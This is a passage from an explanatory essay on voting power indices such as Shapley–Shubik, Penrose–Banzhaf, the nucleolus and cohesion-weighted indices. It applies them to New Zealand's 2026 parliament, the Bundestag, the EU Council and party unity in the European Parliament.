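The Deegan–Packel and Holler indices have more in common with the Shapley–Shubik index than these numbers suggest. Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and Mosquera (2024), in *Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices*, point out that all three satisfy efficiency, the null player condition and symmetry (groups with the same role get the same value). They differ only in the condition that applies when two rules are combined. The Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the transfer condition. The Deegan–Packel index instead requires an average of the two rules' values, weighted by each rule's number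 of minimal winning coalitions, provided that no minimal winning coalition of one rule contains one of the other. Holler's index also requires an average, but weighted by the total number of memberships in those coalitions.

The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division of the prize that gives coalitions the least reason to object. A winning coalition could take the entire prize, so its complaint about a proposed division is the part of the prize its members would not get. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

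In the example, the nucleolus gives the groups 3/8, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Each of the five minimal winning coalitions then gets 5/8 and has a complaint of 3/8. No other division could give all five coalitions more. To see why, suppose the coalition of the two largest groups forms with probability 1/4, each of the three coalitions of the largest group and two 15-seat groups with probability 1/8, and the coalition of the four smaller groups with probability 3/8. Every group is then in the winning coalition 5/8 of the time, so the winning coalition's average share is 5/8 under any division. At least one of the five coalitions must therefore get 5/8 or less.

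Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, interprets these shares as prices that groups charge for joining a coalition. If some groups are in the winning coalition more often than others, demand for them is too high and their prices should rise. At the nucleolus, coalitions can form with probabilities that give every group with a positive price the same chance of being included.

The Shapley–Shubik values don't balance in this way. If each group demanded its value as a share of the prize, the four smaller groups together would take 55 percent, compared with 65 percent for the two largest groups and 68.3 percent for the largest with two 15-seat groups. Each of the smaller groups would therefore choose the other three as partners. The largest group would be included in a coalition only when it made the proposal itself, so its demand is too high.

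A bargaining model by David Baron and John Ferejohn (1989) shows how such prices could arise. A randomly chosen group proposes a division of the prize, which takes effect if a winning coalition accepts it. Otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random. A group accepts any offer at least as good as what it expects if bargaining continues, so the proposer finds the cheapest set of partners that completes a winning coalition, offers each exactly that amount, and keeps the rest.

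Suppose that each group's chance of being the proposer is equal to its nucleolus share. The largest group proposes 3/8 of the time. It pays 1/4 to its partner or partners and keeps 3/4. Another quarter of the time, someone else proposes and pays it 3/8 for its support. On average it gets

3/8 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 3/8,

which is the share it started with. Montero (2006), in *Noncooperative foundations of the nucleolus in majority games*, calls an index with this property "self-confirming" and proves that the nucleolus has it, unlike the Shapley value and other common indices.

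This gives the nucleolus a better foundation in bargaining than the Shapley–Shubik index, although the result depends on each group's chance of making a proposal. Those chances need not match the nucleolus exactly. In the game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], Montero finds that the nucleolus is an equilibrium if the largest group proposes up to half the time, while the Shapley–Shubik values arise only if it proposes exactly 3/5 of the time.

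The nucleolus also has the awkward feature of giving the smallest group nothing in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], even though the two middle groups can win with its help. Either middle group could win with the largest group instead, so the smallest group would be a worse partner at any positive price. The nucleolus therefore fails Felsenthal and Machover's proposed standard that only null players should get zero. The result is less strange as a prediction about money, because a useful group can have too little bargaining power to charge for its help. Laboratory evidence for the nucleolus is mixed, according to *The nucleolus of large majority games* (2014).

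### Can fewer seats bring more power?

Holler's index gives the 20-seat group 2/15 and each 15-seat group 3/15. The Deegan–Packel index ranks them the same way. Both therefore violate *local monotonicity*, the condition that a group with more weight never has less power than a group with less weight. The Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure always satisfy this condition.

The 20-seat group could replace a 15-seat group in any winning coalition and the coalition would still win. It scores lower than a 15-seat group because it needs only the largest group to form a majority. Without it, the largest group needs two of the three 15-seat groups. There are three such pairs, so each 15-seat group appears in more minimal winning coalitions than the 20-seat group does.

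Felsenthal and Machover called such results "a serious pathology" in 1998, as Napel reports. Machover adds that the assumptions behind Holler's index conflict. If everyone can enjoy a benefit in full without leaving less for others, the members of a coalition gain nothing by excluding anyone, so there is no reason to count only minimal coalitions. Machover also points out that if the first three groups in [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] vote together, their coalition contains two minimal ones, the largest group with either of its partners, and the theory does not determine which partner should enjoy the benefit.

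In reply, Holler and Napel (2004), in *Monotonicity of power and power measures*, argue that power may not rise with weight. A party's influence also depends on ideology, existing alliances and how coalitions form, and a small party in the middle can matter more than a large one at the edge. They also ask why researchers who consider monotonicity so important don't simply measure power by voting weights, which can never violate it. Holler, in *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index*, proposes treating the index as a measure of influence instead of prize shares. Holler and Nurmi (2014), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, suggest that the odd rankings draw attention to features of a voting situation that the standard measures miss.

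Holler's index can't be defended by pointing out that a smaller party can be more powerful than a larger one, because its formula uses no information about ideology or alliances. The ranking comes from counting all minimal winning coalitions equally, and Montero's bargaining argument gives a reason to doubt that they would be equally likely. If they were, the 20-seat group would be in the winning coalition 2/5 of the time and each 15-seat group 3/5 of the time. The 20-seat group could then get in more often by asking for less.

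Holler's index gives a more extreme result in New Zealand. New Zealand First belongs to seven of the House's 11 minimal winning coalitions, while National, Labour, the Greens and ACT belong to six each. New Zealand First, with 12 seats, therefore gets 17.9 percent of the power, and National, with 40, gets only 15.4 percent. The count shows that New Zealand First fits into many narrow majorities. But National could replace it in any of them that did not already include National, and New Zealand First could not always replace National.

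### Gaining seats and losing power

Even indices that satisfy local monotonicity can produce surprising results when one compares two parliaments. Political scientists have given names to several of these:

- In the *paradox of redistribution*, a party gains seats but loses power, or the reverse.
- In the *paradox of new members*, an existing member gains power when someone else joins.
- In the *paradox of large size*, parties that merge have less power together than the sum of what they had apart.

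The paradox of new members is easy to produce. In [3; 3, 1, 1], the largest group has a majority and the others have no power. If a group with two seats joins, a majority rises to four seats, giving [4; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The largest group now needs a partner, and the Shapley–Shubik index of each single-seat group rises from zero to 1/6. Luxembourg's gain in the European Community's Council in 1973 was partly of this kind, although the weights changed at the same time. Felsenthal and Machover found that Luxembourg gained again at the enlargements of 1981 and 1995, and they attributed these gains mostly to blunders in setting the weights.

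To see the paradox of size, suppose three groups must all agree to a proposal, so each has an index of 1/3. If two of them merge, the merged group has an index of 1/2, less than the 2/3 its members had before. If the index measures shares of money, these amounts can be added and the merger is a real loss. Penrose–Banzhaf values are chances of being decisive, so adding two groups' values doesn't give an amount that they hold together.

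van Deemen and Rusinowska (2003), in *Paradoxes of Voting Power in Dutch Politics*, looked for all three paradoxes in 13 seat distributions of the Tweede Kamer, using five different indices. van Deemen (2002), in *Echte macht in de Tweede Kamer*, reports some of the results for elections from 1956 to 1998. The chance of a redistribution paradox was about 41 percent for both the Shapley–Shubik index and the normalised Banzhaf index.

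The Dutch Labour Party (PvdA) fell from 49 of the 150 seats in 1989 to 37 in 1994, but its Shapley–Shubik index rose from 25.6 to 27.4 percent. The liberal VVD grew from 22 seats to 31 over the same period, but its index fell from 25.6 to 19.0 percent. The two parties had equal power in 1989 because the Christian Democrats, with 54 seats, could reach the 76 needed for a majority with either of them. Without the Christian Democrats, the PvdA needed the VVD, since all the small parties together would have brought it to only 74. By 1994 the Christian Democrats had lost 20 seats, which left the PvdA as the largest party.

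The 41 percent figure depends on a broad definition of paradox. Van Deemen also counts cases where a party's power changes but its number of seats doesn't, which is hardly a paradox if other parties' seats have changed. In New Zealand, five parties kept the same number of seats between election night and the official count, according to Xinhua. National lost two seats and the Greens gained one, and these changes altered every party's index.

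| Party | Election-night seats | Shapley–Shubik index | Final seats | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 42 | 34.3% | 40 | 31.2% |
| Labour | 36 | 24.3% | 36 | 27.9% |
| Greens | 16 | 11.0% | 17 | 14.5% |
| ACT | 13 | 11.0% | 13 | 11.2% |
| New Zealand First | 12 | 11.0% | 12 | 9.5% |
| Opportunity | 7 | 4.3% | 7 | 2.9% |
| Te Pāti Māori | 5 | 4.3% | 5 | 2.9% |

Opportunity's index fell by a third between the two counts, although its political position became much stronger. On election night the three governing parties had 67 of 131 seats and did not need Opportunity's support, but the final count left them one seat short of a majority. The index gives that coalition no special importance because it treats every ordering of the parties as equally likely.

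A stricter test is to move seats from one party directly to another and change nothing else. If the recipient then has less power, this is the *donation paradox*, which Machover considers a serious fault in any index. It can happen with the normalised Banzhaf index, but not with the Shapley–Shubik index or the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. These two can't fall because the recipient can still complete every coalition it could complete before, including those that contain the donor, since it gains exactly as many seats as the donor loses.

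### Which index answers which question

When parties can only accept or reject a proposed law, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives each party's chance of deciding the result. When parliament chooses a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each party's chance of getting its preferred point.

When a majority can divide a sum of money as it likes, the nucleolus is better justified, because a plausible bargaining process leads to it. In the New Zealand House, it gives National and Labour 5/19 each, the Greens 3/19, ACT and New Zealand First 2/19 each, and Opportunity and Te Pāti Māori 1/19 each.

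| Question | Measure | National | Labour | New Zealand First | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often would the party decide whether a bill passes? | Penrose–Banzhaf | 53.1% | 46.9% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| How often would its position on a scale prevail? | Shapley–Shubik | 31.2% | 27.9% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| What share of a divisible fund could it expect? | Nucleolus | 26.3% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

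If the fund were $100 million, Opportunity could expect about $5.3 million under the nucleolus, but only $2.9 million under the Shapley–Shubik index, read as a share of the prize. National could expect $26.3 million under the nucleolus and $31.2 million under the index. The choice of measure matters less for relative power in a large assembly where no group has many seats, because under suitable conditions the ratio of two groups' power then tends toward the ratio of their weights on all three measures.

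## Does it matter that parties do not vote at random?

After New Zealand's final count, the Associated Press called Opportunity "the decider" in *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a centrist newcomer* (2026). Yet the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index both rank it joint last with Te Pāti Māori. The indices treat every division or ordering of the parties as equally likely, while the journalists assumed the parties would mostly keep to their existing alliances.

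### What alliances do to the numbers

Suppose that National, ACT and New Zealand First always vote together, and so do Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori. The House then has only three voters, and the game is [66; 65, 58, 7].

| Voter | Seats | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, ACT, New Zealand First | 65 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Labour, Greens, Te Pāti Māori | 58 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
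| Opportunity | 7 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The governing alliance is a veto player, because the other two voters have only 65 seats between them. It can win a vote with the support of either one, but not alone, so Opportunity has as much power as the other alliance, which has 58 seats.

Opportunity's gain depends on the opposition's unity as well as the government's.

| How the other parties vote | Opportunity's chance of being decisive |
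|---|---|
| All independently | 6.25% |
| Governing parties together, the rest independently | 6.25% |
| Each alliance together | 25% |
| Each alliance together, and always against the other | 50% |

If only the governing parties unite, any of the other four parties can supply the missing seat. Opportunity is then decisive only when the government votes yes and Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori all vote no. If the two alliances always oppose each other, Opportunity decides every bill that the government supports and none that the government opposes. This case is closest to what the journalists had in mind.

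The election-night count gave the governing parties 67 of 131 seats and already gave Opportunity its seven. With the same alliances, that count would have made the government a dictator and Opportunity a null player.

These results depend on the alliances holding. *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) reported that Chlöe Swarbrick of the Greens would not rule out working with National. Chapman also thought it possible, though unlikely, that New Zealand First leader Winston Peters would threaten to leave the governing alliance. The game would then be [66; 58, 53, 12, 7]. New Zealand First alone could give Labour's side a majority, which Opportunity could not. New Zealand First would be decisive in 3/8 of cases and Opportunity in only 1/8.

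### The case against the indices

The general objection can be set out in four steps:

1. The indices treat all divisions, or all orderings, as equally likely.
2. Real parties have lasting preferences and alliances, so some divisions are much more common than others.
3. A party's real influence depends on how often the divisions in which it is decisive actually occur.
4. The indices therefore misstate real influence.

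The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this case in 1999 and 2001 against using power indices to study the Council of the European Union. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000), Garrett and Tsebelis would count only *connected* coalitions, meaning that if members at 20 and 60 on some scale join a coalition, a member at 40 must belong to it too.

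They also complained that the indices ignore procedure. The European Commission drafts the laws the Council votes on, and drafts pass back and forth between the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament. Whoever chooses the proposal can influence the result without casting a decisive vote. Axel Moberg, an official in Sweden's foreign ministry, added in 2002 that the Council's members usually negotiate until they reach a consensus, or at least a large majority.

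Garrett and Tsebelis also argued that the indices make alliances look irrational. The normalised Banzhaf values of Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal added up to 0.322, but as a bloc the four would have had only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover reply that this confuses influence with shares of a prize. On the unnormalised measure, the bloc would be decisive with probability 0.355, while the four separate values add up to 0.325, although that sum has no clear meaning.

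The economist Max Albert raised a more basic objection in 2003, arguing that the theory of voting power explains and predicts nothing, so it is a branch of probability theory that "can safely be ignored by political scientists". Albert also rejected the *principle of insufficient reason*, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. If nothing is known about the voters, one could just as well assume that every possible number of yes votes is equally likely, which gives different answers.

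### Rules and forecasts

Most defenders of the indices accept the first three steps of the objection. They deny that the objection matters, because they do not use the indices to measure real influence.

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a priori voting power, which depends only on the rule, from *actual* voting power, which also depends on preferences, alliances and diplomacy. In 1995 the Council's four largest members, including Germany and Italy, had ten votes each. The rule's designers gave Germany and Italy equal standing under the rule, but they could not make the two countries equally influential and were not trying to, much as equality before the law does not make people equally successful.

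Felsenthal and Machover accept that a priori power does not validly measure the current influence of known voters on known issues. They add that nobody had found a satisfactory practical way to measure actual power, partly because data on preferences are rarely accurate enough. On this view, Opportunity's 6.25 percent is correct given New Zealand's seats and quota, and the journalists were answering a different question.

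Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, calls random voting "patently false as a general description of any actual voting behaviour" and notes that the inventors of the indices knew this. Shapley and Shubik wanted a standard against which to measure political solidarity or factionalism. Banzhaf distinguished inequalities created by the rules from those that result from free choice, such as the political powerlessness of a Republican in a solidly Democratic state.

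Leech's main argument is that voting weights would be arbitrary if they were set to even out actual power, which depends on how countries vote. France often voted with Germany, and Britain was more independent, so France might get fewer votes because of its alliance and Britain more because it had none. This approach would also give no guidance on how many votes a new member should have.

Some findings need no assumption about how members vote. At the International Monetary Fund, groups of countries elect directors to the Executive Board. In 2003, one group contained Spain with 30,739 votes, Venezuela with 26,841, Mexico with 26,108 and five Central American countries with 9,301 between them. A majority required 46,495 votes. Any two of the three large countries could reach that total, but none could reach it with only the five small ones. The small countries therefore had no voting power,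 as Leech concludes, however the members voted. The finding that Opportunity had no voting power on election night is weaker, because it depended on the governing parties staying together.

Felsenthal and Machover also question whether stable preferences matter in the long run, because the Council deals with many kinds of issue and its member governments change. Britain and Spain might be far apart on fishing and close on another issue. Felsenthal and Machover argue that if nobody can predict who will agree with whom over several decades, treating all divisions as equally likely gives the best available estimate.

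Pajala and Widgrén (2004) found some evidence that no ordering of the members dominated in the Council. They compared the standard Banzhaf index with three versions that use empirical information about the Council, and the averages of the three moved toward the standard index. The argument is weaker for national parliaments. Felsenthal and Machover themselves note that researchers often model these with a fairly stable left–right scale, which they say does not generally suit the Council.

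### Are equal probabilities justified?

In *The voting power approach*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) reject Albert's claim that the theory makes no predictions. They had calculated that the voting rule in the Treaty of Nice would make it much harder for a Council of 27 members to pass anything, and had predicted that the Council would struggle to make decisions unless it lowered the quota. They admit that other theories might make the same prediction.

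Felsenthal and Machover also defend treating every possible division of the votes as equally likely. The principle of insufficient reason can lead to contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but a vote has a finite number of divisions. With 20 voters, there is one way for everyone to vote yes and 184,756 ways for exactly half to do so. Albert's alternative gives both events a probability of 1/21. Felsenthal and Machover say that someone who knew nothing about the voters could not rationally bet on those odds.

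Knowing nothing about the voters does not settle which of the two main indices to use. Straffin's model, in which all voters share the same probability of voting yes, leads to the Shapley–Shubik index, and it also treats possibilities equally. With 20 voters, it gives each number of yes votes from 0 to 20 a probability of exactly 1/21.

Leech avoids the problem by dropping probability. Each member has the right to vote either way, so the rule allows every combination of votes, and a member's power is the number of combinations in which that member can change the result. This count needs no assumption about ignorance, but it no longer measures the member's chance of being decisive.

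The philosopher Christian List, who joined Felsenthal, Machover and Leech in *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, conceded more to Albert, agreeing that the theory has no falsifiable implications of its own. But he regarded it as a theory of measurement and compared power indices with indices of inequality. An inequality index doesn't predict anyone's income, but economists can use it to test claims about what makes countries more or less equal.

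The replies are weakest on the power to choose proposals. Felsenthal and Machover note that several simple games can be combined into a larger one to represent a law that needs the approval of several bodies. They also describe the negotiations before a Council vote as a series of informal polls, in which everyone knows what the formal rule would allow. But a combined game still has only yes and no votes, so it can represent the Commission's veto but not the advantage of deciding what the others vote on. In Napel and Widgrén's example, the chair got a level of 40 from a member who wanted 20 by making the only offer.

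### Alliances within the orderings

Several researchers have tried to build real alliances or preferences into the indices. In 1977 Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley–Shubik index to *a priori unions*, which are groups that have agreed to act together. Owen kept only the orderings in which the members of each union are next to one another. A party's index is the share of these orderings in which it is pivotal.

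Let m be the number of unions and u the number of members in party i's own union. Count only swings in which i joins h whole unions and t members of its own. Then

Owenᵢ = Σ [h!(m − h − 1)! / m!] × [t!(u − t − 1)! / u!].

The first factor covers the order of the unions, and the second covers the order of the parties within i's union. If every party is its own union, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index.

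With Opportunity as a union of one, New Zealand's three unions can be ordered in six ways. The three governing parties can also be ordered in six ways within their union, as can the three opposition parties within theirs, which makes 216 orderings. Opportunity is pivotal in the 36 where it comes after the government and before the opposition, so its index rises from 1/35 to 1/6.

In 1982 Owen made a similar change to the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. To measure a party's power, his version assumes that each of the other unions votes as a bloc and that the members of the party's own union vote independently, with yes and no equally likely in every case.

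| Party | Shapley–Shubik | With unions | Penrose–Banzhaf | With unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 31.2% | 22.2% | 53.1% | 18.8% |
| Labour | 27.9% | 5.6% | 46.9% | 6.3% |
| Greens | 14.5% | 5.6% | 28.1% | 6.3% |
| ACT | 11.2% | 22.2% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| New Zealand First | 9.5% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Opportunity | 2.9% | 16.7% | 6.3% | 25.0% |
| Te Pāti Māori | 2.9% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

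Opportunity is more powerful than National in the last column, which fits the press reports. But a party's seat count no longer affects its power within an alliance. National has 40 seats and New Zealand First has 12, yet they get the same value, because whenever the pivotal party is one of the governing parties, either the first of them to join completes the majority or all three are needed.

The calculation also treats alliances inconsistently. To find National's power, it assumes that the opposition never splits while ACT and New Zealand First vote at random. This makes some sense as a way to measure how much a party could gain inside its alliance by threatening to leave, but it is a poor description of how a government votes.

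The result also depends on which parties belong to which union. If New Zealand First left its union and no other party moved, Opportunity's Owen index would fall from 16.7 to 8.3 percent, and New Zealand First's would rise from 22.2 to 25 percent.

### Positions instead of alliances

Owen and Shapley proposed a *spatial index* in 1989 that uses the parties' positions on policy. Each party is a point in a space whose dimensions are political issues. A proposal pulls policy in some direction, and the parties join in order of how far they lie in that direction, with the keenest first. With two dimensions and a direction at angle θ, a party at (x, y) gets the score

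x cos θ + y sin θ.

The party that completes the majority is pivotal for that direction. Its index is the proportion of all directions in which it is pivotal.

A single left–right line has only two directions. Suppose Opportunity lies between the two alliances and National is the governing party closest to it. From the left, the opposition and Opportunity together have 65 seats, one short of a majority, so National is pivotal. From the right, the governing parties also have 65, so Opportunity is pivotal. Each gets 1/2 and the other five parties get nothing. If New Zealand First were closer to the centre than National, it would get the 1/2 instead of National.

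A second issue spreads power more widely. When any two of three parties can win, the middle party is pivotal, but which party is in the middle depends on the direction along which they are ordered. If the parties' positions form a triangle, each party's index is the angle at its corner divided by 180 degrees. An equilateral triangle gives each party 1/3, the same as the Shapley–Shubik index. Parties at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

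The index still assumes equal probabilities, because it treats all directions as equally likely. There are infinitely many directions, and the index's values depend on how each issue is measured. Doubling the second issue's scale moves the third party to (0, 2) and changes the values from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to about 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, even though no party's views have changed.

Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues' index, which the earlier discussion of influence mentioned, uses distances. Let Δᵢ be the average distance between what voter i wants and the result, and let Δ₀ be the same average for a null player. The index is

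(Δ₀ − Δᵢ) / Δ₀.

Felsenthal and Machover show that this becomes the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, multiplied by a constant, when nothing favours any position. Let R be the average distance to whichever is farther from voter i, the proposal or the existing policy, and r the average distance to the nearer one. A voter gets the nearer one with probability ½ + ½ψᵢ, so

Δᵢ = (½ − ½ψᵢ)R + (½ + ½ψᵢ)r.

For a null player this is (R + r)/2, and the index equals ψᵢ(R − r)/(R + r). Felsenthal and Machover consider the method promising because it keeps the a priori measure and adds information to it. But once preferences are no longer symmetric, the method is open to Napel and Widgrén's objection that a voter can score well merely by wanting what more powerful voters want.

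### Weighting coalitions by how well they fit

Another approach keeps all the coalitions but gives more weight to those whose members are politically close. Jakob Lempp and Thomas Pitz developed such an index for German parliaments in 2017. According to Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *Power index research*, one can measure closeness from experts' assessments, surveys of party supporters, or the parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that helps people choose a party.

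Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, put this into a general form. Each coalition S has a *cohesion* κ(S), which is higher if its members are more compatible. When party i joins a set of other parties S, the resulting coalition gets the weight

κ(S ∪ {i})ᵇ,

which is then divided by the sum of these weights over all coalitions containing i. The party's power is the total weight of its swings. The exponent b determines how much cohesion matters. If cohesion is the same for every coalition, the result is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. For a Shapley–Shubik version, one also multiplies each weight by s!(n − s − 1)!/n! before dividing.

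Pitz and Ferraz prove that only indices of this form meet their axioms, and checked the proofs with the program Lean. But one of the axioms already requires the weights to be proportional to a power of cohesion, so the theorem gives little independent support for the formula.

They apply the Shapley–Shubik version to the German Bundestag elected in 2025, where the centre-right CDU/CSU has 208 seats, the far-right AfD 152, the centre-left SPD 120, the Greens 85 and the Left 64. One calculation uses distance on a left–right scale. Another assumes that no party will form a coalition with the AfD, so any coalition containing the AfD and another party has zero cohesion.

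| Party | Shapley–Shubik | Left–right distance, b = 1 | AfD excluded, no other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 40.0% | 43.6% | 52.2% |
| AfD | 23.3% | 22.2% | 0% |
| SPD | 23.3% | 22.9% | 30.4% |
| Greens | 6.7% | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| The Left | 6.7% | 5.7% | 8.7% |

Left–right distance changes the results very little here, but excluding the AfD changes them a lot. Pitz and Ferraz describe the last column as the Shapley values of the game without the AfD, but that isn't quite right, because their formula keeps the weights for five parties. If the AfD always voted no, the CDU/CSU would have 58.3 percent of the power and the SPD 25 percent.

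The zero for the AfD is reasonable for measuring who can join a government but wrong for votes on laws. If the CDU/CSU proposed a bill and the SPD, the Greens and the Left opposed it, the AfD's 152 votes would decide the result, with or without an agreement. Felsenthal and Machover made a similar point against Garrett and Tsebelis, who required the yes side to be connected but not the no side. Parties can vote the same way without forming a coalition, so there is no reason to apply such a condition to only one side.

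Cohesion can also change quickly. During New Zealand's campaign, National's leader, Christopher Luxon, promised not to work with Opportunity, while Labour and New Zealand First ruled each other out. Two of Opportunity's four swings need National, and the other two need both Labour and New Zealand First. An index that gave zero cohesion to any coalition in which one party had ruled out another would therefore have given Opportunity no power.

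*Kingmaker or spoiler?* (Oliver, 2026) reports that Luxon dropped the promise on the day of the final result. Everyone was trying to negotiate a coalition of the governing parties and Opportunity, but it would still have scored zero, because New Zealand First had ruled out Opportunity and, as Chapman reported, had not yet changed its position.

### Power or prediction?

A party's power is what it could do, which may differ from what it will do. We can test which of these an index measures by imagining that a party's preferences change while everyone else votes as before. A forecast should change, but a measure of power should stay the same because the party has the same options.

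The cohesion index fails this test. New Zealand First could give Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori a majority of 70 seats, but it has ruled out working with Labour. That refusal lowers its score, although it can still vote with Labour. The spatial index also fails, because it gives zero to a small party at the far end of a left–right line, even though that party might become pivotal by moving to the centre.

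Preferences can be included in a way that passes the test. Let P(S) be the actual chance that exactly the parties in S, out of all the others, vote yes. Party i's chance of being decisive is then

Σ P(S), where the sum runs over all of i's swings.

This measure is the same as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure if every division is equally likely. It can account for alliances among the other parties, but it ignores what party i wants. Opportunity's 50 percent when the two alliances always oppose each other is a value of this kind. As long as the alliances hold, it is a better measure of Opportunity's position in December 2026 than 6.25 percent.

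Even this formula takes the other parties' votes as given, so it leaves out threats and persuasion. If New Zealand First votes with National on every bill, its record will look like a loyal partner's. But Peters can give the party's 12 votes to National's opponents, and National may have changed some of those bills to keep them.

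## Treating a whole group as one voter

New Zealand First can threaten to move 12 votes only if all 12 of its members would vote together. Power indices are calculated on the assumption that they would, even if the members only narrowly agreed on the party's position. When a divided group casts all its votes for the side its majority favours, the chamber can pass a bill that most of the chamber's members oppose.

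### How a quarter of the members can pass a bill

Suppose an assembly has groups of 48, 37 and 15 members. A bill has the support of 19 members in the group of 37, 8 in the group of 15 and none in the group of 48. Both smaller groups have a majority in favour, so if every group votes as a bloc, the bill passes by 52 to 48. If members voted individually, it would fail by 73 to 27.

The error can also go the other way. If all 48 members of the largest group support a bill, along with 18 of the 37 in the second group and 7 of the 15 in the third, it has 73 supporters but fails 48 to 52 when all of each group's votes are counted with its majority.

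To find the smallest number of supporters that can pass a bill, let wᵢ be the number of members in group i and W the total. More than half the members of every group voting yes must support the bill, and those groups must together hold more than half the seats. Therefore

supporters > ½ Σ wᵢ > ½ × ½W = ¼W,

where the sum runs over the groups voting yes. In an assembly of 100 the minimum is 26, which is enough if one group has 51 seats and 26 of its members support the bill.

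Each extra layer of bloc voting halves the minimum share of members needed to pass a law. The groups in the European Parliament consist of national parties. If each national party voted as a bloc within its group, and each group then voted as a bloc in the chamber, just over an eighth of the members could pass a law.

Such results occur only when the winning groups are closely divided internally. If at least 90 percent of each group's members agree with its position, a bill that passes under bloc voting must have the support of more than 45 percent of the assembly. The more united the groups are, the less a bloc count can differ from a count of individual members.

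### How united are real groups?

The *Rice index*, which the American sociologist Stuart Rice introduced in the 1920s, is the usual measure of a group's unity in a single vote. If Y members of the group vote yes and N vote no, it is

100 × |Y − N| / (Y + N).

It runs from 0 for an even split to 100 for a unanimous vote. In the example, the group that divides 19 to 18 scores 3, and the one that divides 8 to 7 scores 7.

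Party votes in New Zealand and shows of hands in the Netherlands reveal little about how united parties are. The European Parliament provides much better data, since roll-call votes in the plenary record each member's choice. Its groups also have less control over their members than most national parties do.

Abstentions are common there, so researchers often use an *agreement index* that treats abstaining as a third position. If m is the share of voting members who take the group's most common position, the index is

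100 × (3m − 1) / 2.

A unanimous group scores 100 on the agreement index, and one that splits equally among yes, no and abstain scores 0. A group that divides evenly between yes and no, with no abstentions, scores 25 on the agreement index but 0 on the Rice index, so the two aren't interchangeable.

Political Capital's *Cracks in the façade of Europe's right-wing unity* gives each group's average agreement index over 516 roll-call votes between July and December 2024. The table's last column converts this index into the average share of voting members who took their group's most common position.

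| Group | Politics | Agreement index | Share taking the most common position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre-left | 91 | 94% |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 91 | 94% |
| Greens/EFA | Green and regionalist | 91 | 94% |
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right | 88 | 92% |
| The Left | Left | 82 | 88% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | Far right | 82 | 88% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Right | 77 | 85% |
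| Patriots for Europe (PfE) | Radical right | 71 | 81% |

Weighted by seats, the average share is about 90 percent, but groups occasionally split deeply. In a 2026 vote on access to "free, safe and legal abortion", 73 EPP members voted yes, 53 voted no and 32 abstained, according to EUmatrix's *Plenary Voting Analysis*. The group's Rice index on that vote was 16 and its agreement index was 19. Counting the EPP as a bloc would have given the yes side all of the group's seats, although fewer than half of its members voted yes.

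Many of these divisions run between national parties. Hungary's Fidesz, one of the largest parties in PfE, had a clear position in every roll-call vote it took part in, but it agreed with the other large parties in its group only 58 percent of the time on average. The two PfE parties that agreed most often, from France and Belgium, did so in only 74 percent of votes, while in the Greens, 13 of the 15 pairs of larger parties agreed in more than 90 percent. For PfE, the national party is therefore a better candidate for a single voter than the group is. A model that treated each national party as one voter would have many voters, since the Parliament had 203 national parties in July 2025, 83 of them with only one member.

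### Absences, abstentions and the choice of votes

A unity score depends heavily on how it treats members who vote neither yes nor no. For example, a group of 100 might have 60 members voting yes, 10 voting no, 10 abstaining and 20 absent.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Rice index, which leaves out abstentions and absences | 71 |
| Agreement index, which leaves out absences only | 62.5 |
| Average position, with yes as 100, no as −100 and everything else as 0 | 50 |
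| Rice index, with everything except yes counted as no | 20 |

Researchers count abstentions differently. Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas (2026), in *Analyse de la dynamique politique au sein du nouveau Parlement européen*, use an average position of this kind for 221 roll-call votes from the new Parliament's first year. A group whose members all abstain therefore gets the same score, zero, as a group that splits evenly between yes and no. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* (2025) counts votes against, abstentions and absences together as not supporting a proposal. *Coalition Structure and Polarization in Parliamentary Voting Networks* (2026), on the Italian parliament, separates yes and no votes but combines abstentions with absences.

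Absences are too common to ignore. Members of the European Parliament take part in 82 to 87 percent of roll-call votes on average, according to Brussels Signal's *No show* (2026), so about 90 to 130 members of a full Parliament of 720 miss a typical vote. Absences would not change the winner if every group lost the same proportion of its members, but they can be concentrated in one party. Ireland's Fine Gael, for example, missed all 57 roll-call votes held on 28 November 2024 and no others in that half-year.

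Members sometimes express disagreement by missing a vote. Political Capital found that Fidesz missed 43 votes as a party, including 36 on 13 resolutions that it avoided entirely. Many of those resolutions condemned authoritarian governments. The agreement index leaves absent members out, so it makes PfE look more united on those resolutions than it was.

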